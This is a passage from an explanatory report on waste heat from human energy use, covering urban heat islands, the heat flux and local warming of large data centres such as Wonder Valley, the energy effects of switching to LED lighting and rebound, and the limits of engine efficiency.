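The winter pattern resembled real warming that climate models had failed to reproduce. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the correlation was 0.52 in winter and 0.60 in autumn, but only 0.22 in summer and 0.11 in spring. Zhang and colleagues concluded that energy use was probably a cause of the warming that the models had left out. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from one model and the match is poor for half the year. The researchers also kept sea temperatures the same in all the runs, so the oceans could not respond.

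Real weather records are too short to show whether such warming occurs. If the average winter temperature in a Siberian town has a standard deviation of 2 °C from year to year, the difference between two 25-year averages has a typical random error of 2 × √(2/25) = 0.57 °C, so 1 °C of warming would be hard to distinguish from random variation. In the model, comparing 475 winters with 95 reduces the error to 0.22 °C.

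### Other causes of urban warming

Cities would be warmer than the countryside even if nobody in them used energy. McCarthy, Best and colleagues (2009), in *Climate change, cities, and the urban heat island*, attribute the extra warmth to the city's surfaces as well as to heat from traffic, buildings and people's bodies. Cities are usually 4 to 6 °C warmer than the countryside, according to Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues (2026) in *The data heat island effect*. Zhang and colleagues report that energy use accounts for up to 1 °C of warming in winter, on top of the effect of surfaces.

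When plants and soil evaporate 3 mm of water a day, the evaporation takes up 85 W/m² of heat. Paving the ground stops most of this evaporation, so the heat warms the pavement and the air instead. Lowering the albedo from 0.20 to 0.15 under 240 W/m² of sunlight adds 12 W/m². Walls and roads also store heat by day and release it at night, and buildings slow the wind. In a suburb where energy use releases 9 W/m², lost vegetation therefore contributes far more to warming than energy use does. Energy use contributes most in dense city centres in winter, when sunlight is weak and heating is on.

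In a comparison of urban climate models, those that left out heat from energy use performed at least as well as those that included it (Best and Grimmond, 2014, *The importance of the anthropogenic heat flux*). The heat could still have an effect, because a model that leaves it out can give the right answer if it overestimates something else. Running the same model of the same city with and without the heat better isolates its effect.

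### Air conditioning

An air conditioner that removes 3 kWh of heat from a room might use 1 kWh of electricity, and it releases all 4 kWh outdoors. Only 1 kWh is extra heat for the city. The other 3 kWh entered through the walls and windows or came from people and appliances inside, and most of it would have escaped outdoors later without air conditioning.

Suppose a neighbourhood has 1,500 homes per square kilometre, and each uses 3 kW of electricity for cooling on a hot evening. The air conditioners then release 18 W/m² outdoors. Of this, 4.5 W/m² is extra heat from the electricity, and the rest is heat that the buildings would otherwise have held for longer. The full 18 W/m² matters for people on the street that evening, while the 4.5 W/m² matters for the city's average temperature over several days.

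Outdoor heat also makes people use more air conditioning. According to Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026), a rise of 1 °F (0.6 °C) is enough to increase its use across whole neighbourhoods. If a rise of 1 °C increased electricity use for cooling by 10%, the neighbourhood would release another 0.45 W/m² of heat. At Flanner's 0.4 °C per W/m², that would cause a further 0.18 °C of warming, which would in turn cause another 0.03 °C. The feedback would therefore increase the original warming by about a fifth.

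### The heat flux of a gigawatt data centre

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat on site. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) describes Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest data centre operating in the United States, with a computing demand of nearly 1 GW in July 2026. Its electricity comes from a gas power station about 1.5 km away.

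If a 1 GW data centre occupies 4 square kilometres, its heat flux is:

1,000,000,000 W / 4,000,000 m² = 250 W/m²

That is slightly more than the 240 W/m² of sunlight that the Earth absorbs on average. Spread over 1,000 square kilometres, a circle about 18 km in radius, the same heat comes to 1 W/m². Over the whole Earth it is 0.000002 W/m². A 50% efficient gas power station next door would double all three figures.

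The largest proposed data centres are many times bigger. Wonder Valley, planned for Alberta, Canada, would have a 9 GW gas power station. The Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation, which opposes how the province approved the project, commissioned an assessment from Robert Davies, a physicist at Utah State University. Davies estimates that the power station would burn fuel at a rate of 16 to 18 GW, as MacPherson (2026) reports in *O’Leary’s Data Centre Will Be One of Earth’s Largest Heat Sources*. Nearly all of this energy would become heat on a site of about 65 square kilometres, which gives 250 to 280 W/m².

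The arithmetic in the estimate is sound, since generating 9 GW of electricity at 50% to 56% efficiency takes 16 to 18 GW of fuel. Only about half of the 18 GW of fuel would become electricity. Heer (2026), in *CBC News Updates Article About ‘Wonder Valley’ Data Centre Complex*, questions the 18 GW because it is twice the project's stated capacity and exceeds Alberta's electricity generation, but both of those figures measure electricity, not fuel.

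CBC News first reported that the site would release as much heat each day as 23 Hiroshima bombs. It later rewrote the story, and Davies described his numbers as a first-order estimate meant to convey scale. The comparison is roughly correct for total energy, at about 1.5 million billion joules a day. But a bomb releases its energy almost instantly in one place, while a data centre's heat spreads through a continuous flow of air, so the total is a poor guide to how warm the surroundings would become.

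| Heat source | Heat released | Area | Heat flux |
|---|---|---|---|
| World energy use | 20 TW | Whole Earth | 0.039 W/m² |
| The 86 squares of Zhang and colleagues | 6.67 TW | 6.5 million km² | 1.0 W/m² |
| Central wards of Tokyo, rough average | 42 GW | 627 km² | 67 W/m² |
| 1 GW data centre | 1 GW | 4 km² | 250 W/m² |
| 1 GW data centre and surroundings | 1 GW | 1,000 km² | 1 W/m² |
| Wonder Valley | 16 to 18 GW | 65 km² | 250 to 280 W/m² |
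| Wonder Valley and surroundings | 16 to 18 GW | 1,000 km² | 16 to 18 W/m² |

### From heat flux to air temperature

Wind determines how much the air warms. If air crosses a site of width w at speed u, and the heat mixes up to a height h, the warming is:

ΔT = P/(1,200 × u × h × w)

P is the heat released in watts, and warming a cubic metre of air by 1 °C takes 1,200 joules. A 169 MW data centre 500 m wide warms the air by 0.9 °C if the wind blows at 3 metres per second and the heat mixes up to a height of 100 m.

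Wind and mixing height matter as much as the amount of heat. Davies also assessed a similar project in Utah, and predicted that it would warm the area by 5 °F (3 °C) during the day and 28 °F (16 °C) at night. KSL's *Scientists share concerns over proposed mega data center in Box Elder County* gives the project's area as about 40,000 acres (162 square kilometres) and its eventual power as up to 9 GW. For 17 GW of heat and a width of 13 km, the formula gives a warming of 0.7 °C on a day when the heat mixes up to 500 m in a wind of 3 metres per second, and 11 °C on a calm night when it mixes up to only 100 m in a wind of 1 metre per second. The 11 °C figure is probably too high as an average, because hot exhaust from gas turbines would rise well above 100 m, so Davies's night-time figure looks like an extreme case.

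### What measurements near data centres show

In 2026, Marinoni and colleagues estimated that data centres warm the land around them by an average of 2 °C. They used satellite measurements of surface temperature from 2004 to 2024, at 500 m resolution, for thousands of sites outside dense cities. For each site, they compared the temperature after the data centre opened with the average for the previous five years. The increase ranged from 0.3 to 9.1 °C and was still 1 °C 4.5 km away. They calculated that more than 340 million people could be affected.

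The data centres could not have released enough heat to cause this warming. Judge (2026) points out in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* that most of them used only about 10 to 20 MW. A surface at 15 °C emits an extra 5.4 W/m² of infrared for each degree it warms. Keeping all the land within 4.5 km of a data centre 1 °C warmer would therefore take about 340 MW, or 17 to 34 times what such a site releases, even without counting the heat that the wind carries away.

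Marinoni and colleagues also suggest that data centres could explain 2 °C of unusual warming in Aragón, a Spanish region of 48,000 square kilometres. By the same calculation, warming the region that much would take roughly 500 GW, more than ten times Spain's average electricity use.

They did not compare the data centres with similar new buildings, such as warehouses, so they cannot separate the heat of the servers from the effect of building on open land. Judge argues that concrete roofs and car parks alone could explain the warming. He works for the Uptime Institute, which serves the data centre industry, but the energy calculation supports him.

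A later study by Jiawei Jing and colleagues, described in *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026), did use control sites. It analysed 13 years of satellite images of 12 data centres near Tokyo. During the day, the ground became 1.8 to 2.2 °C cooler once a data centre opened, because its roof reflected more sunlight than the fields it replaced. At night, when heat from the servers should be easiest to detect, clusters of data centres warmed the ground by less than 0.3 °C. At sites in drier climates, night-time warming began during construction, before the servers were running. Jing works for a development corporation, which may have an interest in the result, but this design is much better suited to finding the cause.

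Satellites measure the temperature of roofs and ground, but data centres release most of their heat into the air. Researchers at Arizona State University therefore attached fast temperature sensors to cars and drove them upwind and downwind of four data centres near Phoenix at the same time. The sites used 36 to 169 MW. Between June and October 2025, the air downwind was 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer on average, and at most 2.2 °C warmer. The researchers could detect no effect beyond about 540 m, although Facilities Dive reports warming of 1.3 to 4 °F (0.7 to 2.2 °C) in neighbourhoods at that distance.

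Comparing the two sides at the same moment rules out the weather and the city's general warmth as explanations, but not the data centres' own roofs and car parks, which also warm the air passing over them. Still, the heat from the servers is enough to explain the measurements by itself, since the formula gives 0.9 °C for the largest site. In Jing's study, the air could also warm by up to 1 °C within a few hundred metres of cooling vents in dry climates. Both studies therefore indicate that the effect is real but very local.

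Simulations can isolate the servers' heat completely. Hu, Shehabi and colleagues modelled California in July 2023 with and without heat from data centres, on a grid of 4 km squares, in *Spatially concentrated heat emissions from data centers lead to localized urban warming*. The heat totalled 5.5 to 5.7 GW, which averaged only 0.013 W/m² over the whole state, but about 160,000 people lived in squares where it exceeded 20 W/m². The simulated warming was strongest in these squares and weakened with distance. The total looks high because it equals about a sixth of California's average electricity use. If the real figure was lower, the warming would be smaller in roughly the same proportion.

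Complaints during heatwaves are much weaker evidence. Judge reports that residents of Slough, a data centre hub near London, blamed the data centres for temperatures above 36 °C in June 2026. CBS News' *Is a massive data center hub heating up a town outside London?* reports that researchers think residents probably do feel the heat. Showing how much of the heat came from data centres would require measuring air temperature upwind and downwind of them, as in Phoenix.

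### Local limits

The main limits on how much heat people can release in one place are cooling water, air temperature and permits.

Evaporating water removes heat effectively, but 1 GW takes about 0.4 cubic metres of water a second, or 13 million cubic metres a year. For 9 GW it would be 116 million. Energi Media's *O’Leary’s Gas-Powered Data Centre Emissions Could Wipe Out Alberta’s Coal Phaseout Gains* puts Wonder Valley's water demand at the equivalent of one-third to two-thirds of what all Alberta households use. The region already suffers from drought. A river can also carry heat away without evaporation, but 1 GW warms a flow of 100 cubic metres a second by 2.4 °C, which can harm fish.

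Cooling with air alone avoids the water use but needs more fans and electricity. It also works less well in hot weather, and a data centre downwind of another draws in air that is already warm. Operators can space sites farther apart or choose a cooler or windier location.

Permit requirements can stop a project long before physical limits do, though few permits deal with heat. According to Harper, no major data centre market requires developers to assess the effect on temperature before they build. Judge writes that all planning systems require an environmental impact analysis, but Alberta exempted Wonder Valley from one. MacPherson (2026) reports in *O’Leary Data Centre Megaproject Faces Two New Applications for Judicial Reviews* that the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation has since asked for two more judicial reviews of provincial decisions about the project.

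None of these limits caps the world's energy use, because people can build somewhere else. A rule that allowed an average of only 1 W/m² over every 1,000 square kilometres of land would still permit 149 TW on land alone, more than seven times the world's present use. Building elsewhere helps less as the total grows. At 4,000 TW, the global ceiling for 6 °C of warming, heat released entirely on land would average 27 W/m². Ordinary countryside would then exceed the 20 W/m² that marks out California's most concentrated data centre districts today, and the wind would bring air that other regions had already warmed.

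## What replacing incandescent lamps with LEDs changes

A light-emitting diode (LED) gives as much light as an incandescent lamp for about an eighth of the power, so it releases about an eighth of the heat. Replacing all the world's remaining older lamps with LEDs would cut world energy use by at most about 1.6%. If energy use grew by 2% a year, this would postpone the heat ceiling by about ten months, or less if cheaper light led people to use more of it.

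### How lamps make light

In a filament lamp, an electric current heats a thin tungsten wire to about 2,500 °C, which makes it glow. A photon, or packet, of green light carries about nine times the typical heat energy of an atom at that temperature. Few atoms therefore have enough energy to emit visible light, and most of the radiation is infrared, whose photons carry less energy. In *Maximum Spectral Luminous Efficacy of White Light*, Murphy (2013) calculates that an ideal radiator at 2,800 kelvin, close to the filament's temperature, emits only 6% of its energy at wavelengths between 400 and 700 nanometres, roughly the range that people can see. The share is 37% at 5,800 kelvin, the temperature of the Sun's surface, but a tungsten filament would melt at about 3,700 kelvin.

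A fluorescent lamp produces light by passing current through mercury vapour rather than by heating a wire. The vapour gives off ultraviolet, which a coating on the glass turns into visible light.

An LED consists of two layers of semiconductor, one with spare electrons and one with vacant places for them. A voltage pushes electrons across the boundary, where they drop into the vacancies, and each drop can release one photon. The material determines how much energy they lose in each drop, and so the colour of the light. Most white LEDs produce blue light, and a coating converts part of it to yellow and red. Almost none of the light is infrared. An LED still gets warm, because some electrons drop without releasing a photon, some photons never leave the chip, and the coating and electronics lose some energy as heat.

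### Lumens and the limit for white light

The lumen measures how bright light looks to the eye. The eye is most sensitive to green light at 555 nm, where one watt gives 683 lumens. A watt of red light at 633 nm gives only 160 lumens, and a watt of infrared gives none.

Luminous efficacy is the number of lumens a lamp gives per watt of power it draws. Murphy splits it into two factors:

η_L = η_S × η_E

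η_S is the number of lumens per watt of radiation, and η_E is the share of electricity that becomes radiation. A filament lamp has an η_E of around 90%, but its η_S is only about 15 lumens per watt (lm/W), compared with about 320 lm/W for an LED. In 2013 Murphy examined a small LED lamp with an η_E of only 17%. A typical new LED now produces 100 lumens per watt of electricity, which implies an η_E of about 31%, and the best produce 230, which implies about 72%.

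Even if η_E were 100%, the efficacy could not exceed η_S, whose maximum depends on how good the white has to be. Murphy puts this maximum at 250 to 370 lm/W. Sunlight's spectrum, limited to 406–697 nm, gives 260 lm/W and shows colours almost perfectly. Narrowing the range to 453–663 nm raises this to 348 lm/W, but the light no longer looks white. Light that closely matched the eye's sensitivity would reach 488 lm/W and look green. Four pure colours could in theory give 408 lm/W and still show colours well, but only if they were balanced precisely.

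*Light production metrics of radiation sources* (2013) gives only 179 lm/W for a flat white spectrum from 380 to 780 nm, because much of the light in that range is almost invisible. Murphy gets 253 lm/W for a flat spectrum from 406 to 697 nm.

The table compares the power that different light sources need to produce 800 lumens, enough for a small living room. The efficacies of halogen lamps, compact fluorescent lamps and LEDs come from the IEA's *The next wave of LED lighting* (2026). The candle figure combines 13 lumens, from Fouquet and Pearson's *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (2012), with an assumed 80 W from burning wax.

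| Source | Luminous efficacy | Power for 800 lumens |
|---|---|---|
| Wax candles | 0.16 lm/W | 4,900 W (62 candles) |
| Filament lamp | 13 lm/W | 60 W |
| Halogen lamp | 20 lm/W | 40 W |
| Compact fluorescent lamp | 50 lm/W | 16 W |
| Typical new LED | 100 lm/W | 8 W |
| Best LED | 230 lm/W | 3.5 W |
| Ideal white light | 250 to 370 lm/W | 2.2 to 3.2 W |

### One room, two lamps

Suppose a 60 W filament lamp lights a room of 20 square metres. The filament radiates about 53 W, of which 3.2 W is visible light, and the gas in the bulb carries away the other 7 W as heat. An 8 W LED produces about 2.5 W of visible light and loses the other 5.5 W as heat inside the lamp.

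The visible light becomes heat as well. If the walls and furniture absorb 40% of the light each time it strikes them, only 1% remains after nine reflections. Light crosses a room in about ten billionths of a second, so nine reflections take about a ten-millionth of a second. The filament lamp therefore heats the room with 60 W and the LED with 8 W.

An LED releases less heat than a filament lamp only because it draws less power. The difference does not come from turning more energy into light, since the LED produces slightly less light energy than the filament lamp.

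The filament lamp accounts for 150 W of heat and the LED for 20 W, including the heat lost in generating their electricity at a 40% efficient power station.

A little light escapes through the window. Suppose the room has 2 square metres of uncurtained glass that lets 80% of the light through, and 83 square metres of other wall, floor and ceiling surfaces that absorb about 40% of the light striking them. Just under 5% of the light then leaves through the glass, which for the LED is about 0.12 W. Most of this strikes the ground or other buildings. If a quarter reaches the sky, 0.03 W escapes, or 0.4% of the LED's power. For the filament lamp the share is nearer 1%, because ordinary glass also lets through much of its infrared.

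Satellite data can be used to check the total for the whole world. *Satellite imagery reveals increasing volatility in human night-time activity* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) maps changes in night light from 2014 to 2022. Its figures imply that by 2022 the Earth's lit areas sent up about 440 megawatts per steradian, the unit of solid angle. If those areas look equally bright from every direction, the total is π times as much, or 1.4 GW. The true average could be half or twice that, because the satellite passes after midnight, misses most blue light and includes gas flares, and because no place is dark all day. Even twice 1.4 GW would be only about 1% of the electricity used for lighting, and 0.014% of world energy use.

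### Heating and cooling

In cold weather, the filament lamp's extra 52 W helps warm the room, so after a switch to LEDs the heating system has to supply that heat instead. In hot weather, the switch leaves an air conditioner with less heat to remove.

The table shows how much fuel the switch saves while the lamp is on, assuming that power stations are 40% efficient, gas boilers are 90% efficient, and heat pumps and air conditioners each move three units of heat per unit of electricity.

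| Room | Effect of losing 52 W of lamp heat | Net fuel saving |
|---|---|---|
| No heating or cooling | None | 130 W |
| Gas boiler | Burns 58 W more gas | 72 W |
| Electric heater | Draws 52 W more electricity | 0 W |
| Heat pump | Draws 17 W more electricity | 87 W |
| Air conditioner | Draws 17 W less electricity | 173 W |

For a household that heats with gas during half of its lighting hours and runs an air conditioner during a quarter of them, the average saving is 112 W instead of 130 W, or 14% less. The correction is smaller if the lamp's heat collects under the ceiling or leaks into the loft. Large offices often need cooling for much of the year because of the heat from people and equipment, so the switch can save more fuel there than was needed to generate the electricity the lamps no longer use.

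### Lighting's share of world energy

Estimates of how much electricity lighting uses differ mainly in what they include. The IEA estimates that lighting in buildings and outdoors used about 2,200 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, or 8% of world electricity demand. This figure leaves out lighting in industry and agriculture. Estimates from industry and other experts that include industrial lighting range from 2,500 to 3,500 TWh. According to IEA 4E's *The Role of LED Lighting in Climate*, J. Norman Bardsley of the International Solid-State Lighting Alliance puts the total for 2025 at about 3,600 TWh, or 12%.

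These totals equal an average of 0.25 to 0.41 TW of electricity. Comparing this with the world's 20 TW requires converting it into primary energy. Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* reports that renewable sources generated about a third of the world's electricity in 2025. If most of the rest came from fossil fuels and about a tenth from nuclear power, each unit of electricity took about two units of primary energy. Lighting therefore accounts for 0.5 to 0.8 TW, or 2.5% to 4% of world energy use.

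Signify's *Unlocking negawatts* (2025) estimates that replacing all conventional lamps with LEDs by 2030 would save 1,402 TWh a year. This is best treated as an upper figure, because Signify makes lamps and the saving is 40% of even the 3,500 TWh estimate. It equals 0.16 TW of electricity, or 0.32 TW of primary energy, which is 1.6% of total primary energy.

If energy use is 1.6% lower, growth of 2% a year takes 0.8 years longer to reach any given level. The table compares this with extreme cases in which lamps use no energy.

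| Change | Primary energy saved | Share of 20 TW | Delay at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete switch to LEDs (Signify) | 0.32 TW | 1.6% | 0.8 years |
| Lighting in buildings and outdoors uses no energy | 0.50 TW | 2.5% | 1.3 years |
| All lighting uses no energy (Bardsley's total) | 0.82 TW | 4.1% | 2.1 years |

These delays are based on the assumptions that lighting keeps its share of energy use as the total grows, and that all the energy saved would otherwise have become added heat. But if a lamp runs on wind power, replacing it reduces added heat only when someone uses the spare electricity in place of fuel.

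Much of the saving has already happened. The IEA calculates that without the improvements of the past decade, indoor lighting would use about 1,300 TWh more each year. Homes would account for over 500 TWh of this, and shops, offices and other services for 800 TWh. The total is nearly as much as Signify expects to be saved by replacing the remaining lamps.

### A thousandfold gain, and perhaps threefold to come

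Murphy uses lighting to argue that efficiency cannot support economic growth forever. His chart of lighting since the Middle Ages runs from candles through gas lamps and filament lamps to LEDs. A candle gives 0.16 lm/W; a typical LED gives about 600 times as much light per watt, and the best gives about 1,400 times as much. Murphy puts LEDs only a factor of three from the limit for white light. He draws a line that rises tenfold per century and reaches that limit before 2100.

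A threefold gain at that pace takes 48 years. Recent progress has been much faster. According to the IEA, the average efficacy of LEDs has roughly doubled since 2015, and at that rate a threefold gain would take about 16 years. The best LEDs have less room to improve, since their 230 lm/W is already between 62% and 92% of the limit. Once lamps reach the limit, producing more light will take proportionally more energy.

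The thousandfold figure also overstates the gain from electric light. The US National Academies point out that a candle burns its fuel on the spot, while an LED depends on power stations and a grid, whose efficiency matters too. If each unit of electricity takes two units of primary energy, the gain is 300-fold for a typical LED and 700-fold for the best. Cleaner or more efficient power generation could therefore reduce the primary energy per lumen even after lamps stop improving.

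A stronger objection is that the limit applies only to producing white light, whereas what people want is to see. A room lamp that spreads 800 lumens over 20 square metres gives an average of 40 lumens per square metre. A reading lamp that puts 300 lumens per square metre on half a square metre of desk needs only 150 lumens, so it gives a reader more light for about a fifth of the energy. Sensors that switch lamps off in empty rooms also save energy. In principle, much larger savings are possible, because the pupils of a person in the room take in only about a millionth of the room lamp's light. In practice, most people like a room to be bright throughout, so Murphy's factor of three is a fair estimate for ordinary lighting, though it is not a physical limit on seeing.

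### How rebound works

Efficient lamps make light cheaper, so people may use more of it. This extra use is called rebound. A rebound of 20% means that only 80% of the expected energy saving occurs. If rebound exceeds 100%, energy use rises, which economists call backfire.

The size of the rebound depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If lamps become k times as efficient and the price of electricity stays the same, light becomes k times cheaper. With an elasticity e, people use k^e times as much light, and the energy for it changes by a factor of:

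k^e / k = k^(e − 1)

Replacing a 60 W lamp with an 8 W LED gives k = 7.5. With an elasticity of zero, energy use falls by 87%. With an elasticity of 0.6, it falls by 55%, because people use 3.4 times as much light. At 1, energy use stays the same, and at 1.7 it quadruples. The formula leaves out the cost of the lamps and the energy used for other things people buy with the money they save.

Fouquet and Pearson use two imaginary characters to show that anyone predicting how a gain in efficiency will affect energy use has to assume an elasticity. An "efficiency optimist" expects a 10% gain in efficiency to cut energy use by 10%, and so assumes an elasticity of zero. A "lazy economist" expects no change in energy use because the price of energy has not changed, and so assumes an elasticity of one.

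### Three centuries of British lighting

Fouquet and Pearson measured the elasticity by reconstructing the price and use of light in Britain since 1700. They took candle prices from the records of colleges, a hospital and the Navy, and later prices from gas companies and government statistics. They calculated the amount of light in lumen-hours by multiplying the fuel used for lighting by the efficacy of the lamps. They then estimated elasticities over fifty-year periods, each starting a year after the one before, and for each year averaged the estimates from all the periods that included it.

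| Year | Price of a million lumen-hours (in pounds of 2000) | Light per person (thousand lumen-hours a year) | Price elasticity | Income elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 8,000 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 1850 | 2,600 | 13 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 1900 | 250 | 255 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 1950 | 18 | 3,100 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2000 | 2.5 | 13,000 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The price of light fell more than 3,000-fold in two centuries, while total use rose 40,000-fold. Until about 1900 the price elasticity of demand was mostly above 1, so more efficient lamps led people to use more energy for lighting. Gas brought better light to the middle classes from the 1840s, and kerosene lamps brought it to poorer households from the 1860s. In the twentieth century the elasticity was between 0.4 and 0.8, so more efficient lamps saved energy, but only about half as much as they would have if people had not used more light in response.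 Demand also rose with income. A 10% rise in income led people to use about 35% more light in the 1890s, but only about 3% more by 2000.

The exact elasticities are uncertain. Fouquet and Pearson discarded the large negative income elasticities that the method produced for 1850 to 1870, which would mean that people bought less light as they grew richer. They also acknowledge that the early data are weak and that the method could have shaped the results. But the broad change doesn't depend on the method. Light use per person rose about 230-fold in the nineteenth century, compared with about 60-fold if price and income elasticities had both been 1. In the twentieth century it rose about 50-fold, compared with about 500-fold under the same assumption.

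Their comparison for 2000, a 100 W filament lamp lit for four hours a day, is too low. Thirteen million lumen-hours a year is about 36,000 a day, and a 100 W lamp that gives 1,500 lumens would have to be lit for almost 24 hours a day to supply that.

### The case for constant rebound

Jeff Tsao, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, and his colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2010. They combined the British history with estimates for countries on six continents, from candles to modern electric lamps. Their data fitted a simple rule, in which people spend a constant 0.72% of economic output on light:

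light per person = 0.0072 × output per person / cost of light

Both elasticities are then 1, so better lamps save no energy. Sandia National Laboratories' *LEDs promise brighter future, not necessarily greener* reports Tsao's view that LEDs may be "the next step in increasing human productivity and quality of life" instead of a way to use less energy. According to Fouquet and Pearson, Tsao's group projected that by 2030 people could use ten times as much light and twice as much energy to produce it. *The Economist* suggested that making filament lamps compulsory might save more energy than banning them.

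The disagreement is partly about data. In slides presented at the World Bank, Tsao and Simmons (2010) put British light use in 2000 at 46 million lumen-hours per person, including fluorescent and other discharge lamps, compared with 13 million in the table above. The higher figure makes a slowdown in the twentieth century look much weaker. The rule also covers users whose light consumption differs by a factor of more than 100,000, so a threefold shortfall in rich countries would hardly show.

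Tsao's group argued that short studies miss rebound because new uses for light take decades to appear. This is reasonable, and enough time has now passed to test the rule. IEA 4E reports Bardsley's finding that electricity use for lighting rose from 2,650 TWh in 2000 to 3,600 TWh in 2025, while the average efficacy of lamps roughly doubled, so the amount of light grew about 2.7-fold. World economic output roughly doubled over the same period. If electricity prices stayed about the same, the rule would predict four times as much light and twice as much energy use, but energy use rose by only 36%. Rebound and rising incomes therefore more than cancelled the saving from efficiency, but the response was weaker than the rule predicts.

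### Is the demand for indoor light saturating?

Demand for lighting in American buildings appears to be saturating. In *2020 U.S. Lighting Market Characterization*, Lee, Donnelly and Phillips (2024) combined building audits, surveys and sales data to estimate how many lamps homes and commercial buildings had and how much electricity those lamps used.

| | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamps installed | 7.9 billion | 8.3 billion | 8.1 billion |
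| Average hours of use per day | 4.3 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Average power per lamp | 45 W | 37 W | 23 W |
| Electricity used per year | 524 TWh | 386 TWh | 244 TWh |

Electricity use for lighting fell by more than half in ten years, although commercial floor space grew by about 1.9% a year. A strong rebound should have appeared as more lamps or longer hours of use. The survey can't rule out some rebound, because people may have chosen brighter lamps and its figures for hours of use in homes come from a 2012 study. But a large rebound is unlikely to have come from brighter lamps alone. Worldwide, the IEA finds that electricity use for lighting in buildings has been roughly stable for a decade, while floor area grew by more than 20%.

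American industrial and outdoor lighting, unlike lighting in homes and commercial buildings, used more electricity in 2015 than in 2010, although LEDs had spread furthest outdoors. Buildings' *US DOE publishes Lighting Market Characterization documenting SSL march* gives totals for all lighting of 700 TWh in the previous survey and 641 TWh in 2015. Subtracting homes and commercial buildings leaves 176 TWh for industrial and outdoor lighting in 2010 and 255 TWh in 2015. Part of the increase may be due to a more complete count.

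Poor households have also responded more strongly than rich ones. Reviews cited by Fouquet and Pearson put rebound in household lighting at 5% to 20%, but a study of poor rural households in India in the 1990s found 50% to 200%. A family with only a kerosene lamp has more uses for extra light than a family whose home is already well lit.

### Light outdoors

Outdoor lighting is still increasing. Li and colleagues used 1.16 million daily satellite images to measure brightening and dimming separately. Between 2014 and 2022, brightening added light equal to 34% of the 2014 total and dimming removed 18%, for a net rise of 16%. Europe became 4% darker, with falls of 33% in France and 22% in the United Kingdom. Li and colleagues attribute the European decline to LEDs, energy-saving rules and measures against light pollution.

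Observers on the ground report much faster change than the satellite rise of 16%, which averages about 2% a year. Brown (2026), in *A child who can see 250 stars today may see fewer than*, describes a study of 51,351 naked-eye observations of the night sky. A child born where 250 stars are visible might see fewer than 100 from the same place at eighteen. TechSpot's *We're losing the night sky as light pollution makes it 10% brighter* (2026) puts the brightening at about 10% a year, which would make the sky more than five times as bright in eighteen years.

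The satellite sensor detects wavelengths of about 500 to 900 nm, so it misses the blue part of an LED's light, and it records light going upwards after midnight. People watching the stars see the blue light, as well as light from signs and windows that leaves sideways and scatters in the air. Because air scatters blue light more than orange, replacing an orange sodium street lamp with a white LED can brighten the sky even if the lumens stay the same. Sky brightness therefore probably overstates the growth in light, while the satellite understates it.

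Neither kind of data measures rebound directly. Li and colleagues attribute more than half of the sudden brightening to new non-residential buildings and to electrification, and much of that would have happened with older lamps. The decline in France shows that cheap light doesn't have to lead to more light where governments and towns restrict it.

### How much light people might eventually want

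In the mid-2000s North Americans used about 100 million lumen-hours each per year, five times the world average. If ten billion people used that much with the best LEDs available today, they would need:

10 billion × 100 million lumen-hours / 230 lm/W = 4,300 TWh a year

This averages 0.5 TW, only a fifth more than Bardsley's estimate of present use.

Growing food indoors could require far more. A person consumes food energy at a rate of about 120 W. If crops turned 2.5% of the light into edible energy and lamps turned 70% of their electricity into light, feeding one person would take about 7 kW, and feeding ten billion about 70 TW. That is more than three times present world energy use, and few people would grow staple crops this way while sunlight is free.

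If demand for ordinary lighting does saturate, a complete switch to LEDs would postpone the heat ceiling by about a day and a half instead of ten months. The switch would save 0.32 TW, which is 0.008% of energy use at 4,000 TW, the ceiling for 6 °C of warming.

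## How far efficiency can go in engines, heating and computing

If every engine, heater and appliance worked as well as the laws of physics allow, the world could have the same services using about a ninth of the energy. Better buildings and vehicles could save more. But at 2% growth a year, a ninefold gain would postpone the heat ceiling by only about 110 years. Some services, such as making aluminium from ore, need a minimum amount of energy. Travel, warmth and some kinds of computing have no known minimum, although in practice they always use some energy.

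### Devices and the services they provide

The petrol car described earlier burns 20 MJ of fuel to drive 10 km at 100 km/h, and 5 MJ of that reaches the wheels. A perfect engine would cut the fuel to 5 MJ but no further, because the car would still have to push air aside, flex its tyres and brake. The energy for pushing air aside is:

E = ½ × ρ × C × A × v² × d

Here ρ (rho) is the density of air, 1.2 kg/m³, v is the speed, 27.8 m/s, and d is the distance, 10,000 m. C × A is the car's frontal area multiplied by a factor for its shape, about 0.65 m². The result is 3 MJ, whatever engine the car has. Driving at 50 km/h would reduce it to 0.75 MJ. A train that floated on magnets in an airless tunnel and recovered all its braking energy would need almost no energy for a level journey.

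Cullen (2009), in *Engineering Fundamentals of Energy Efficiency*, calls engines, motors and boilers conversion devices, because they turn energy into a more useful form. Car bodies and buildings are passive systems, in which useful energy becomes low-temperature heat while it provides a service. Only conversion devices have a theoretical maximum efficiency, since a perfectly insulated house would need no heating.

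### Carnot's limit

An engine that runs on heat can't turn all of it into work. Suppose it takes heat Q₁ from a source at temperature T₁ and releases heat Q₂ to cooling water at a lower temperature T₂, both in kelvin. The source loses entropy of Q₁/T₁ and the water gains Q₂/T₂. Total entropy can't fall, so Q₂/T₂ must be at least Q₁/T₁. The work is Q₁ − Q₂, which gives a maximum efficiency of:

(Q₁ − Q₂)/Q₁ = 1 − T₂/T₁

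Carnot's limit, named after the French engineer Sadi Carnot, is the largest fraction of heat that an engine can turn into work. For a power station with steam at 600 °C (873 kelvin) and cooling water at 20 °C (293 kelvin), it is 1 − 293/873 = 66%. Using the Celsius temperatures in this formula would wrongly give 97%. At the 66% limit, generating 1 GW of electricity would take at least 1.5 GW of heat, compared with 2.5 GW at an efficiency of 40%.

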